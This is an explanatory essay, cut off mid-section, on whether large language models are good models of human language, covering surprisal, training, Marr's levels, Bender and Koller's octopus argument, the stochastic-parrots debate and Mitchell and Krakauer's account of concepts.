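# The limits of large language models as models of human language

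## What language models do and what it means to model human language

A large language model is a neural network, a computing system that learns from examples, trained to predict missing or next pieces of text. Such models run inside ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants, which answer questions, translate, write essays and hold conversations in many languages. Their success has revived the old question of what enables people to speak and understand a language, and how much of it a machine could learn from text. Many linguists, cognitive scientists and philosophers hold that language models reproduce only the form of language, its observable side, such as written characters, sounds or signs, and lack the meanings, concepts, bodily experience and social stakes behind human speech. Others reply that a system could hardly predict text so well without learning much of the structure of language,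 and perhaps some of its meaning.

Supporters and critics of language models as models of human language agree that these systems write fluently. This fluency is recent. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, recall that a leading neural model of 2011 produced sentences such as "The wild pasteured with consistent street forests were incorporated by the 15th century", and that its makers praised the output as mostly grammatical. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that current models reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell the machine from a person. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, argues against treating these systems as models of human cognition, yet calls the generation of plausible text their "undisputed strength".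 The two sides disagree about whether a system that writes as people do has anything like the grammar, understanding or purposes that people have when they write.

### Predicting the next word

A language model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the context "So long and thanks for" and four candidate words. The table adds each word's surprisal, a measure of how unexpected the word is in its context.

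| Next word | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 1.18 |
| the | 0.33 | 1.60 |
| your | 0.15 | 2.74 |
| that | 0.08 | 3.64 |

The formula for surprisal is the negative logarithm, to base 2, of the word's probability given the context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | context)

The surprisal of "all" is −log₂ 0.44, or 1.18 bits. A word that is certain to come next has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. "That" is a little more than half as probable as "your", so its surprisal is a little less than one bit higher. The four probabilities in this example add up to one, but a real model spreads its probability over a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens or more, which may be whole words or parts of words.

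To generate text, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. After "So long and thanks for all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77 in the example. The probability of the two words together is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and their surprisals add up to 1.18 + 0.38 = 1.56 bits. A model can assign a number to any sentence this way, but the number depends on more than grammar. Futrell and Mahowald cite the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old", to which GPT-2, a model from 2019, assigns a total surprisal of about 49 bits. The grammatical sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired" gets about 55 bits because its words are rarer.

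Training also uses surprisal. The network receives a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. A training program then adjusts the network's weights so that the token that really came next becomes slightly more probable. Over many repetitions, this lowers the average surprisal of the training text. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Jurafsky and Martin point out how much a good guess can require. Having registered that roses, dahlias, and peonies are all flowers helps in completing "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", and having picked up some arithmetic helps with "The square root of 4 is". Researchers disagree about whether a network that fills such gaps knows anything about flowers.

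### From text predictors to assistants

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, having trained it only on text. The model continued text well but followed requests badly. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with GPT models, in which a user asks for an explanation of the moon landing suitable for a six-year-old. The model responds with another request, for an explanation of gravity to a six-year-old. This is a plausible continuation of the text, but it is useless as an answer.

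After the initial phase, called pretraining, developers now add several kinds of training. In instruction tuning, the model is trained on a large collection of requests paired with good responses. It still learns by predicting tokens, but only those of the response. In training from human feedback, people, or other models standing in for them, compare two responses to the same request, and further training makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. Around 2022, OpenAI also trained a separate model to predict these human ratings and supply the feedback automatically. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, credits this method with making the launch of ChatGPT possible. More recently, developers have added tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, where a program rewards the model for a correct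 result whether or not its output matches any text that a person wrote.

Some language models are now multimodal, meaning they learn from images, sound or other data as well as text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for example, lists text, code, images, audio and video among the pretraining material. Some systems can also act by sending a command to a search engine, a calculator or another program, receiving the result as new text in their context, and using it to choose their next step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a system that outputs only text, but the company tested it on visual tasks and on operating a computer. Google DeepMind (2026) gave a robotics version of Gemini extra training on tasks that involve reasoning about physical surroundings.

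Some of the best-known arguments in this debate target text-only systems, so these changes affect what the arguments can establish. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues argue that text alone does not teach meaning because it lacks grounding, the connection of words to things outside language such as objects, perceptions, actions or other people. A captioned picture supplies one such connection, and a program that fails when it runs supplies another. Whether such connections are enough is a separate question. A human rating records only which of two replies somebody preferred, which is weak evidence about what the words refer to. Still, the leading systems are no longer trained only on text. Arguments from other premises, such as that models have no living body or that they need far more words than a child hears, are as strong as they were in 2020.

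The difference between old and new systems also affects how to interpret experiments. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) note in *surprisal is Not a Theory* that psycholinguists often work with GPT-2, partly because several studies have found that its surprisals track human reading effort better than those of larger models. A present-day assistant may not fail where GPT-2 does. An assistant's success after training on pictures and human ratings also does not show what a learner could get from text alone.

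Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that language models cannot reason or understand because they merely predict tokens. Prediction is only part of the training, since later stages reward other things. Nor does the training task fully describe what a model does, because a network may develop quite elaborate internal procedures that improve its predictions. Millière and Buckner accept that the training task and data plausibly constrain what a model can learn, but they argue that in many cases researchers can find out what a trained model can do only by studying it.

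### The abilities in question

Human verbal ability has several parts, which the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" can illustrate. Grammar requires "are" rather than "is" because the verb agrees with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". Word meaning covers what a speaker understands about keys and cabinets, for example that a key can lock a cabinet. In real-time comprehension, the listener takes in the sentence word by word, forming expectations and revising them within fractions of a second. Reasoning lets the listener conclude from the sentence that the keys are not in the lock. In conversation, the sentence may be a hint, an offer or a reproach, depending on who says it to whom. The listener has to work out the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker wants to convey or bring about, and can ask "Which table?" if in doubt.

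Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, draw a broader distinction between formal competence (command of a language's rules and regularities) and functional competence (the ability to understand and use language in the world). A system may be strong in one and weak in the other, so a single verdict on its "language" is likely to mislead. For example, perfect subject-verb agreement would not show whether a system can understand hints.

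### Three senses of "model"

The word "model" causes trouble of its own, because a system can model human language in at least three senses.

A model of human language can imitate what people say or write without reproducing how they process language. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM coined the term "language model" in this sense while working on speech recognition between 1975 and 1985. In older speech recognisers, one component works out which sounds a recording probably contains, and the language model helps to choose among the possible transcripts by estimating how probable each sequence of words is. The language model only has to rank the transcripts well and need not work as a listener does. Houghton, Kazanina and Sukumaran apply the same distinction to today's systems, which they think succeed extremely well at providing a model for language but are not detailed models of human linguistic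 processing.

Researchers can also use a language model as a measuring tool. Psychologists estimate how predictable a word is by asking people to complete sentences. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", common answers are "hive", "swarm", "bee" and "nest", and the share of people who give a word is its cloze probability. A language model can quickly give a comparable figure for every word of any text, and researchers can compare the resulting surprisals with reading times to test whether unexpected words take longer to read. Resnik approves of this use because it requires no claim that the model works like a mind. Researchers still need to check the tool, however, because models of similar size may not be interchangeable. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared three models of roughly equal size and found that they build up their probabilities in quite different ways inside the network.

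The most demanding sense of modelling is explanation, in which the model shows how people process language. For this Resnik requires structured correspondences, meaning that the parts of the model and the relations between them match parts and relations in the human case. Good predictions do not guarantee such a match. The best Earth-centred models of the solar system predicted the motions of the planets to several significant figures, as Ladyman and Nefdt point out in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*. They conclude that a model that keeps predicting well has probably captured real regularities, so they count language models as good scientific models of certain aspects of language, even if the mechanisms stay hidden. Popescu-Belis is more sceptical, arguing that someone who can build a clock understands how to measure time, whereas engineers have built chatbots without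 learning much about how human minds process language.

Futrell and Mahowald take a position between treating language models as tools and treating them as explanations of human language. They call them "model systems", which researchers study because these systems share some properties with what the researchers want to explain, as geneticists study fruit flies. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) takes an extreme position, arguing that the models are useless for linguistics because human language rests on an internal system for building hierarchical thoughts, while the models analyse strings of words.

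### Marr's three levels

Much of the argument about explanation relies on a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 book *Vision*. Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why (the computational level), what procedure it uses (the algorithmic level), and what physical machinery carries out that procedure (the implementation level).

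The University of Edinburgh course notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis* summarize Marr's own example, a cash register. The register computes a sum, which the theory of addition describes. Neither the order of the items nor an item priced at zero changes the total. The procedure is to add the rightmost digits first and carry when the result exceeds nine, and the machinery consists of wires and transistors. A register with gears could follow the same procedure, and one that works in binary could reach the same totals by different steps, so a customer could not tell from the receipts alone which kind of register produced them.

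Language models plainly differ from human brains in their machinery. Popescu-Belis finds nothing in the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, that corresponds to the brain's specialised language areas or its varied synapses, and notes that training a large model takes gigawatt-hours of energy, whereas a brain uses less than one kilowatt-hour a day. It is harder to tell whether models and people use similar procedures to process language. Resnik imagines two aliens who absorb nearly everything ever written within a year, become superb conversationalists and let scientists probe their "brain-boxes". Resnik asks why anyone would expect the mechanisms in those boxes to match the ones in human heads.

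Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answer that a match between how models and people process language is still worth looking for. Artificial networks for vision show striking parallels with the visual system, and networks with different designs can arrive at similar internal representations, which then serve as hypotheses about the brain. These findings justify looking for a match in language but don't show that one exists. Polished text doesn't reveal the procedure that produced it, so the evidence has to come from where human readers slow down, what kinds of errors people and models make, and how a network's sentences change when experimenters alter its internal states.

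## Bender and colleagues: text alone does not teach meaning

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, made an influential argument that no system can learn meaning from text alone. Bender and Koller (2020) wrote *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) because researchers in their field had begun to write that models such as Google's BERT "understand" or "comprehend" language, and the popular press had followed. They thought these descriptions confused the form of language with its meaning. They define a language model narrowly, as any system trained only to predict strings, and hold that such a system has "a priori no way to learn meaning". The claim is a priori because it rests on reasoning about what the training data contain, not on experiment.

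### Form, conventional meaning and intent

Bender and Koller begin with definitions. People produce form, which includes movements of the mouth or hands as well as writing, with a communicative intent, such as informing someone, making a request or just being sociable. Meaning is then a relation M between the set E of expressions and the set I of intents:

M ⊆ E × I

E × I contains every possible pairing of an expression with an intent. M contains only the pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. For example, M pairs "Open the window!" with the wish to have a window opened, but not with the wish to learn somebody's date of birth. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e.

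One expression can serve many intents, as with the sentence about the keys on the table, yet part of what it means stays the same. Linguists call the constant part its conventional or standing meaning. Each language supplies a second relation C, which pairs expressions with their conventional meanings, the set S:

C ⊆ E × S

Bender and Koller leave open what a conventional meaning is. They require only that it can be interpreted against something outside language, for instance by checking whether a sentence is true in a model of the world. C therefore connects language to something outside it, as M does.

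A conversation uses both relations. The speaker has an intent i and chooses an expression e whose standing meaning s suits the situation. The listener hears e, reconstructs s, and then uses knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind to reason towards i. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". By convention the name refers to a French emperor, but the listener has to work out that the photographer wants them to tuck a hand inside their coat.

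A text-only training set contains expressions but no intents or conventional meanings, so Bender and Koller conclude that it gives a learner too little signal to acquire either M or C. They compare the learner to someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese dictionary, a case the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in 1990. The person cannot succeed, because every definition leads only to more Chinese words. A larger dictionary would not help, and Bender and Koller regard the quantity of training text as irrelevant for the same reason.

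Bender and colleagues accept that the models can learn something of value. They write that BERT has probably learned "something about meaning", in the sense that similarity between words partly reflects meaning.

### The octopus test

A thought experiment illustrates the argument. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. O also notices that certain words turn up in similar contexts. But O has never seen the things A and B write about, so it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. One day O grows lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

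As long as A sends small talk about daily life on the island, O may go undetected. Such messages are mainly social, and a reply only has to fit what came before. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks how B got on with it. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to and cannot build the device. But B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A mentioned ropes and nails, so O sends that. A may well accept the reply, though in Bender and Koller's view only because A supplies all of its meaning. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. They write that O would fail at this point, except that the bear eats A before A can notice the deception.

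Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear problem, and it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" They then wrote a longer prompt in which a survivalist gives advice. In one of the five completions, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

The story resembles the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rule books. Searle assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's and denies that anyone in the room understands them, but Bender and Koller deny that a learner who had seen only form would answer that well. A good enough transcript from a text-only system would therefore count against Bender and Koller's claim but not Searle's.

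The octopus test has obvious faults as a way to test machines. Bender and Koller admit that giving advice about the bear takes reasoning and creative thinking as well as understanding words, so the octopus could fail for several reasons. A human B who had never heard of bears might do no better. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) adds that an octopus who joins a conversation out of loneliness must already have some concept of communication and a desire for it, which makes O an odd stand-in for a language model. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) finds that the test has the same severe drawbacks as the original Turing test.

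In *To Dissect an Octopus*, a reply to the paper, Julian Michael (2020) considers most such complaints irrelevant because the story is an illustration, not a diagnostic test. Bender wrote in the conference's online chat that the purpose was "to show what is missing in O's (and thus modern LM's) input". B's answers depend on experience with ropes, coconuts and frightened friends, and the cable doesn't transmit that experience to O.

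### Code, photographs and infants

Bender and Koller offer two narrower cases that, unlike the octopus's, don't require quick thinking. In the first, a language model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but gets no data from running the programs. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. The test is to execute a program and give the correct output. In the second, a model trains on English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing connecting any sentence to any picture. The test is to answer how many dogs are jumping in a given photograph.

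Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous, and they mean them to be. The tests are unfair because of a specific gap in the training data. The gap is easiest to see in the photograph case, where the model has words and pictures of dogs but lacks the pairs that join them, and the meaning relation consists of pairs. Whether a learner could reconstruct the pairs from separate words and pictures is a factual question. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map word representations from language models onto those of vision models.

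The paper then turns to children, since people often suppose that a child learns a language just by hearing it. Catherine Snow and colleagues noted in passing in 1976 that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. Patricia Kuhl found that infants learning English learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a live speaker, but not after exposure to Mandarin television or radio. Many researchers think learning depends on joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. In work by Dare Baldwin, toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a label from somebody who shared their attention, but not from somebody speaking behind a screen. Michael Tomasello and Michael Farrar observed toddlers at 15 and 21 months and found larger vocabularies among those whose caregivers more often named what the child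 was already looking at.

Bender and Koller infer that machines should not be expected to learn meaning from form either. The inference is weak, because a learner very different from a child, with far more text, might still do so. Some of the studies also give the argument little support. The Dutch children saw moving pictures with the words on television, so they had the link to objects that the octopus lacks, yet they learned no German. Kuhl's infants failed to learn differences between sounds, which Bender and Koller define as part of form, and language models master written form without social interaction. These findings are better evidence that children need social interaction than that meaning cannot be learned from text.

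### Stochastic parrots

A year later Bender returned to the subject with Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (credited as "Shmargaret Shmitchell"). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about other matters, such as the environmental harm from training and the biases in text collected from the web. Its famous passage describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", guided by probabilities of how those forms combine, but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Stochastic means governed by chance.

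Bender and colleagues also explain why the output seems meaningful. They write that no communicative intent, model of the world or model of the reader's state of mind lies behind the generated text. Readers supply what is missing, because they are ready to take a string in a language they speak as a message from someone who has something to convey and is accountable for it. In the octopus thought experiment, A reads the octopus's messages this way. The habit works well between people, but it makes a reader's impression of a machine's writing a poor basis for judging the machine.

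Bender and colleagues support their claim by stating that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". In *🎯🦜*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) reads the passage sympathetically line by line, but points out that much of the web consists of people sharing thoughts with listeners. Salvaggio defends the statement by arguing that the data record only the surface of those exchanges and not the intent. The clause about the reader's state of mind is the hardest for Salvaggio to accept, because an industry now adjusts models to an imagined reader, for instance by training them on human ratings.

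The phrase soon became a slogan. In the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, Bender publicly debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on whether chatbots understand. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post from 2026, counts at least seven claims that people make under the label, including that a model merely tabulates which word follows which, that it does not reason, and that it cannot be held accountable for what it writes. Evidence about a network's internal workings can refute the claim about tabulation but has little bearing on accountability. Critics can therefore switch to another claim when one is refuted, without noticing or without admitting it.

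Two of the authors restated their position in 2026. In a March 2026 post, Margaret Mitchell distinguishes language models from the larger AI systems built around them and does not count those systems as stochastic parrots. She presents the phrase as a warning to people who associate fluent language with intelligence and so wrongly conclude that a fluent model is intelligent. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* accepts the warning but doubts that the phrase was originally used to make that argument.

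In a May 2026 post, Bender calls the phrase a description, not a hypothesis, and calls the 2020 paper an argument. Bender also allows that models trained on images together with text may meet the paper's definition of understanding, though in an "extremely thin way". Bender and Koller had already allowed for something similar in 2020, when they wrote that a learner could conceivably acquire meaning from form combined with grounding data, to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. A captioned photograph links the word "dog" to what a dog looks like, but gives very little information about why someone would mention the dog.

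Even as a description, the phrase can be tested against evidence, because descriptions can be false. Researchers can examine a network to investigate whether it combines word sequences haphazardly and whether it uses anything like a model of the world. The claim about intent and accountability is harder to test because it depends on what one requires of a speaker.

The restatements also bear on an objection in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, which presents defenders of the phrase with a dilemma. If the argument covers only systems trained on string prediction, it no longer applies to the leading models. If defenders apply it to systems trained on images and rewarded for correct results, they go beyond its premises. Mitchell and, more cautiously, Bender accept the narrower scope. The 2020 argument excludes more than multimodal systems, however. Bender and Koller exempt models trained on reading-comprehension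 tasks, because such datasets specify how one piece of text relates to another, and they list dialogues marked for success among the possible sources of grounding. Instruction tuning and human ratings look much like these, so by the paper's own terms, the argument probably doesn't cover even an assistant that has never processed an image.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) sets the same limit on the argument, noting that it does not justify strong predictions about models trained mainly, but not exclusively, on language modelling. The paper also describes researchers who cited Bender and Koller as the reason for a new regularisation technique, which constrains a network during training. A model trained with that technique still learns only from form, so if the argument is sound, the technique cannot help it learn meaning.

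### Definition or learnability

What a learner could get from text alone remains an interesting question even if no leading system learns only from text. The answer depends on defining meaning as a link between language and something outside it, and on the claim that text carries too little information for anyone to learn that link.

The argument depends largely on its definition of meaning. If learning a word's meaning includes being able to pick out what it refers to, a system that only takes in and produces text obviously falls short. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* calls the proof straightforward and convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning, but not under all of them. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point using the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between sense and reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference,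 the planet Venus, but different senses, because they present the planet in different ways. Someone who counts sense as part of meaning can argue that language models capture some of it. Philosophers who locate a word's meaning in its relations to other words have even less reason to accept the conclusion. Bender and Koller anticipated this reply and answered that such definitions ignore "a core function of language", conveying communicative intents.

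Even if one accepts their definition, the conclusion does not follow from it alone, because data that contain no intents may still contain information about them. Michael notes that statisticians routinely infer things they never observe. For example, given a diary that records only how many ice creams somebody ate each day, a statistician could use a model to infer that there are two kinds of day, and which days belong to each, without learning that one kind is hot. Michael cautions that success in such cases depends on strong assumptions that the statistician builds into the model.

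Bender and Koller's own wording leaves room for this reply. They describe the messages in the cable as a projection of the speakers' intents through the meaning relation into linguistic form. A shadow is also a projection, and one can learn a good deal about an object from its shadows. Bender and Koller nevertheless call it "hopeless" to reconstruct the intents from the forms alone. That judgement doesn't follow from the definition, so it has to rest on the claim about learning.

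Michael tests it with a thought experiment about colour. Suppose O has worked out from the messages where every colour word lies on three scales (light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out) but does not know what the scales are. O then swims to the island, and A demonstrates the ends of each scale. O can now apply "lavender" correctly, although nobody has pointed to anything lavender. Michael concludes that O learned the word's meaning partly underwater and partly on land. Bender conceded something close to this in the conference chat, writing that a learner with a "toe hold" in meaning could in principle combine it with the structure of language "to get a long ways".

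After this exchange, both sides accept that text alone does not reveal which end of the colour scale is light and which is dark, so some connection to the world is needed. They disagree mostly about how much. Michael thinks a very small connection could plausibly be enough, but the colour story only illustrates that possibility. Colours fall neatly on a few scales, and it is far from clear that promises, jokes or coconuts do. Other philosophers have developed the underlying idea that relations among words can mirror relations among things, and *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that some of them were drawn to it specifically as an answer to the octopus argument.

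Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that the Java code on GitHub is full of unit tests, short pieces of code that state what a program should return for a given input. For example, *assertEquals(square(4), 16)* states that the program *square*, given 4, should return 16. The colleagues suggested that a learner might conceivably work out from such tests what Java programs do. Bender and Koller agreed in their 2020 paper, but replied that the learner's human developers would have to equip it to identify and interpret unit tests, which would amount to partial grounding.

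Michael disputes that condition. A model that reaches *assertEquals(square(4),* in a file has to predict what comes next, and the best way to do so is to work out the square of four. The ordinary training task therefore creates a need to run the program, even if no one singles out unit tests. Code also contains less direct clues. For instance, positions in a list nearly always fall within the list's length, which limits what the arithmetic in the surrounding code can be doing. Michael does acknowledge that programmers choose which cases to test, and that a learner that cannot run experiments may be unable to separate their habits from the rules of the language. Later models support his view at least in part. *Polly Wants a Better Argument* observes that modern systems do seem to have access to the meaning of Java, though many have learned from more than plain text.

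The concession is hard to limit to code, because ordinary writing also contains worked sums, questions with their answers, and instructions followed by reports of the results. If such passages count as partial grounding, then real text was never pure form, and the argument does not apply to real language models. If they count as form, then form can carry information about outcomes, and the claim that models cannot learn meaning from form alone is too strong.

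In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a short paper on teaching the debate to undergraduates, Guerzhoy (2024) compares O to an astronomer. Astronomers watched lights move across the sky for centuries, without being able to affect them, before they had a correct account of the motion. Many theories fit the observations, so astronomers also needed Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler theory, other things being equal. Guerzhoy sees no clear reason why an octopus with the same preference could not settle on the simplest world that would explain the messages.

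The comparison is somewhat generous to the octopus, because astronomers can see the stars, while O sees only what others write. Guerzhoy addresses this in a set of teaching questions. O lives in the sea and feels the tides, so it could work out the words for tides from messages that vary with them. Guerzhoy treats this shared experience as "cheating" and asks students whether constants such as π could help O in the same way. The ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter is the same for an octopus as for an islander, so a mathematical text may give O a starting point for learning meaning that a text about coconuts does not.

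### How the predictions have fared

Besides defining meaning, Bender and Koller drew conclusions about what a text-only system would be unable to do, and some of these are specific enough to check.

In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and published five continuations. Four contained a number (seven, six, ten and five), and the fifth turned into a story. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". The broader claim was wrong. Michael reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen tried the paper's prompts on GPT-3, also a text-only model, and got correct answers to the arithmetic. Guerzhoy cites a 2023 study by Nayoung Lee and colleagues in which small transformers learned to add integers. He thinks Bender and Koller underestimated how far a network's built-in tendencies can lead it towards a model of the world that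 the data describe.

GPT-2's failure was poor evidence in any case. Its training rewarded plausible continuations of web pages, whether or not they were true. Michael remarks that people are more likely to write "pigs fly" than "pigs walk". A model may therefore give a false answer because false answers are common after a given prompt, even if it could have produced the right one.

The bear example has proved less decisive. With some coaxing, Branwen got reasonable-sounding advice from GPT-3. Michael gives GPT-3 little credit for this because its training text almost certainly included guidance on handling wildlife, while the story was meant to show B coping with something new.

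Bender and Koller considered whether O could keep up the deception without learning meaning, and replied that O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses, since people constantly have new things to convey. But anyone who knows how to carry digits can do endless sums without memorising the answers, and a network that learns such a procedure doesn't need to memorise them either. Bender and Koller themselves credit O with generalising across words. Current models plainly do more than recall stored answers. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* describes them as reasoning at the level of human experts in contest and research mathematics, where a new problem has no answer to look up. These models refute the claim about memorisation, but they don't show that text alone would have been enough, because they have had much training beyond text prediction.

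Translation was meant to be a harder test. In 2018, Guillaume Lample and colleagues built systems that learned to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if such systems ever matched those trained on translations, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion. Today's assistants translate well, but they don't provide this test, because the web text they learn from includes many translations. Even if a system succeeded without translated examples, it might not change many minds. Bender and Koller suggested that they would take such a result to mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. An opponent could fairly ask which result they would have accepted as a refutation.

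The broadest prediction is that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Passing any particular test cannot disprove this, because a more sensitive one may always exist. Millière and Buckner report that current models succeed in short, controlled Turing tests, but this does not disprove the prediction either, both because the tests are short and because the models have learned from more than text. *The Singleton Fallacy* rejects the prediction. It grants that a text-only model could not recognise a bear or act on an instruction, but maintains that such a model could in principle master language much as a human speaker does.

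These predictions are relevant to Bender's statement that the 2020 paper is an argument and not an empirical hypothesis. The statement is accurate for the central thesis, and the abstract already used the words "a priori", so it isn't a late excuse. Bender also said in the 2020 chat that whether O could fool A was not really the point, which is consistent with the statement. But Koller took a different position in the same chat, agreeing that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner that had seen only form. The sentence about "any pure LM" is also a forecast on any reading.

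An argument that leads to a false forecast has a fault somewhere. Bender and Koller could reply that arithmetic doesn't require a grasp of meaning, but they chose it as an example of interpreting language in terms of an external world. They could also reply that text full of correct sums is partly grounded, but that would extend their concession about unit tests to most of what language models read. Or they could keep the thesis and drop the forecasts, but then nobody could use the thesis to predict what a text-only system will get wrong.

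## Mitchell and Krakauer: fluency without humanlike concepts

Bender and Koller argue from what text leaves out. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, and David Krakauer, an evolutionary theorist, instead ask whether language models have what people have when they understand something. Both work at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. In *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) mostly review a dispute among AI researchers, but they also argue that the models of the day wrote fluently without the concepts that people rely on. They leave open whether a system without such concepts might understand in some other way.

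### A field split in half

Until a few years earlier, AI researchers generally agreed that their systems did not understand the data they processed, but large language models ended that agreement. One researcher became convinced by LaMDA, a Google system trained on text and then on dialogue, that such models understand many concepts "in a very real sense". The neural network pioneer Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning disagreed, writing that a system trained only on language could not come close to human intelligence, even if it were trained "until the heat death of the universe". Sceptics attributed the impression that these models understand to the Eliza effect, people's tendency to credit a machine with understanding at the faintest hint of humanlike language. The effect is named after Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot, which fooled people even though it was a simple program.

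Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 poll of active researchers in natural language processing. Of the 480 respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that some generative model "trained only on text" could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some nontrivial sense". Other researchers ran the poll, although Krakauer's remark in Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?* (2023) that "we surveyed AI researchers" could suggest otherwise.

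A single possible model with unlimited data would be enough to make the item true, yet about half the respondents rejected it. But someone could agree with the item and share all of Mitchell and Krakauer's doubts, because it mentions neither existing systems nor humanlike understanding. The poll also predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now. Three years after the poll, the AI researcher Keyon Vafa said in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that there was still "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for something to understand.

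### Concepts as causal models

Mitchell and Krakauer concede that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition. They propose that it rests on concepts, which are mental models of categories, situations, events, and one's own state and self. These models include knowledge of causes, such as the fact that turning a key moves a bolt. Someone with this concept of a key can recognise an unfamiliar design as a key (abstraction), work out what would have happened with the wrong key (counterfactual reasoning), try another key to test a guess (intervention), and tell a child why the door won't open (explanation). Mitchell and Krakauer wrote that current AI systems lacked these abilities, though the largest language models had shown "limited sparks" of them.

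Human concepts also let people understand things with simple models and little data, and see what causes what. Mitchell and Krakauer compare the growth of this understanding to the history of astronomy. Ptolemy described the planets' paths with circles moving on circles, Kepler replaced these with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with a concise theory of gravity. Mitchell and Krakauer think people have a strong innate drive for this kind of understanding, both in science and in everyday life.

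Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* uses a scale devised by Jacob Andreas of MIT to describe how much of the world a model captures. A look-up table returns only the answers stored in it. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where the planets will be relative to one another tomorrow. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how Earth's orbit would change if the Sun's mass rose by five percent. Mitchell suggests that a language model's ability to track who is doing what in a story might count as an orrery, but reports little evidence of anything like a detailed causal simulator.

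Krakauer made a similar point about GPT-4 in Nautilus. When people hear that a trolley is rolling downhill towards a cat, they picture the scene and may ask how smooth the slope is or what wheels the trolley has. Krakauer holds that human language depends on a mental model of physics, and that GPT-4 had no such model it could use.

This account of concepts is open to dispute. Mitchell and Krakauer acknowledge that cognitive scientists disagree about how far concepts are innate and how far they depend on the body, language or culture. People also use many words, such as "aspirin" and "inflation", with little grasp of the causes involved, so the account describes human understanding at its best. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *Beyond World Models* that world models are an inadequate basis for claiming that AI systems understand as people do.

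### BERT and the word "not"

Those who credited language models with understanding often pointed to benchmarks, standard sets of test questions with names such as "General Language Understanding Evaluation". Google's language model PaLM often equalled or beat people on them. Mitchell and Krakauer object that giving the tests such names presupposes what they are supposed to show, that a system needs understanding to do well.

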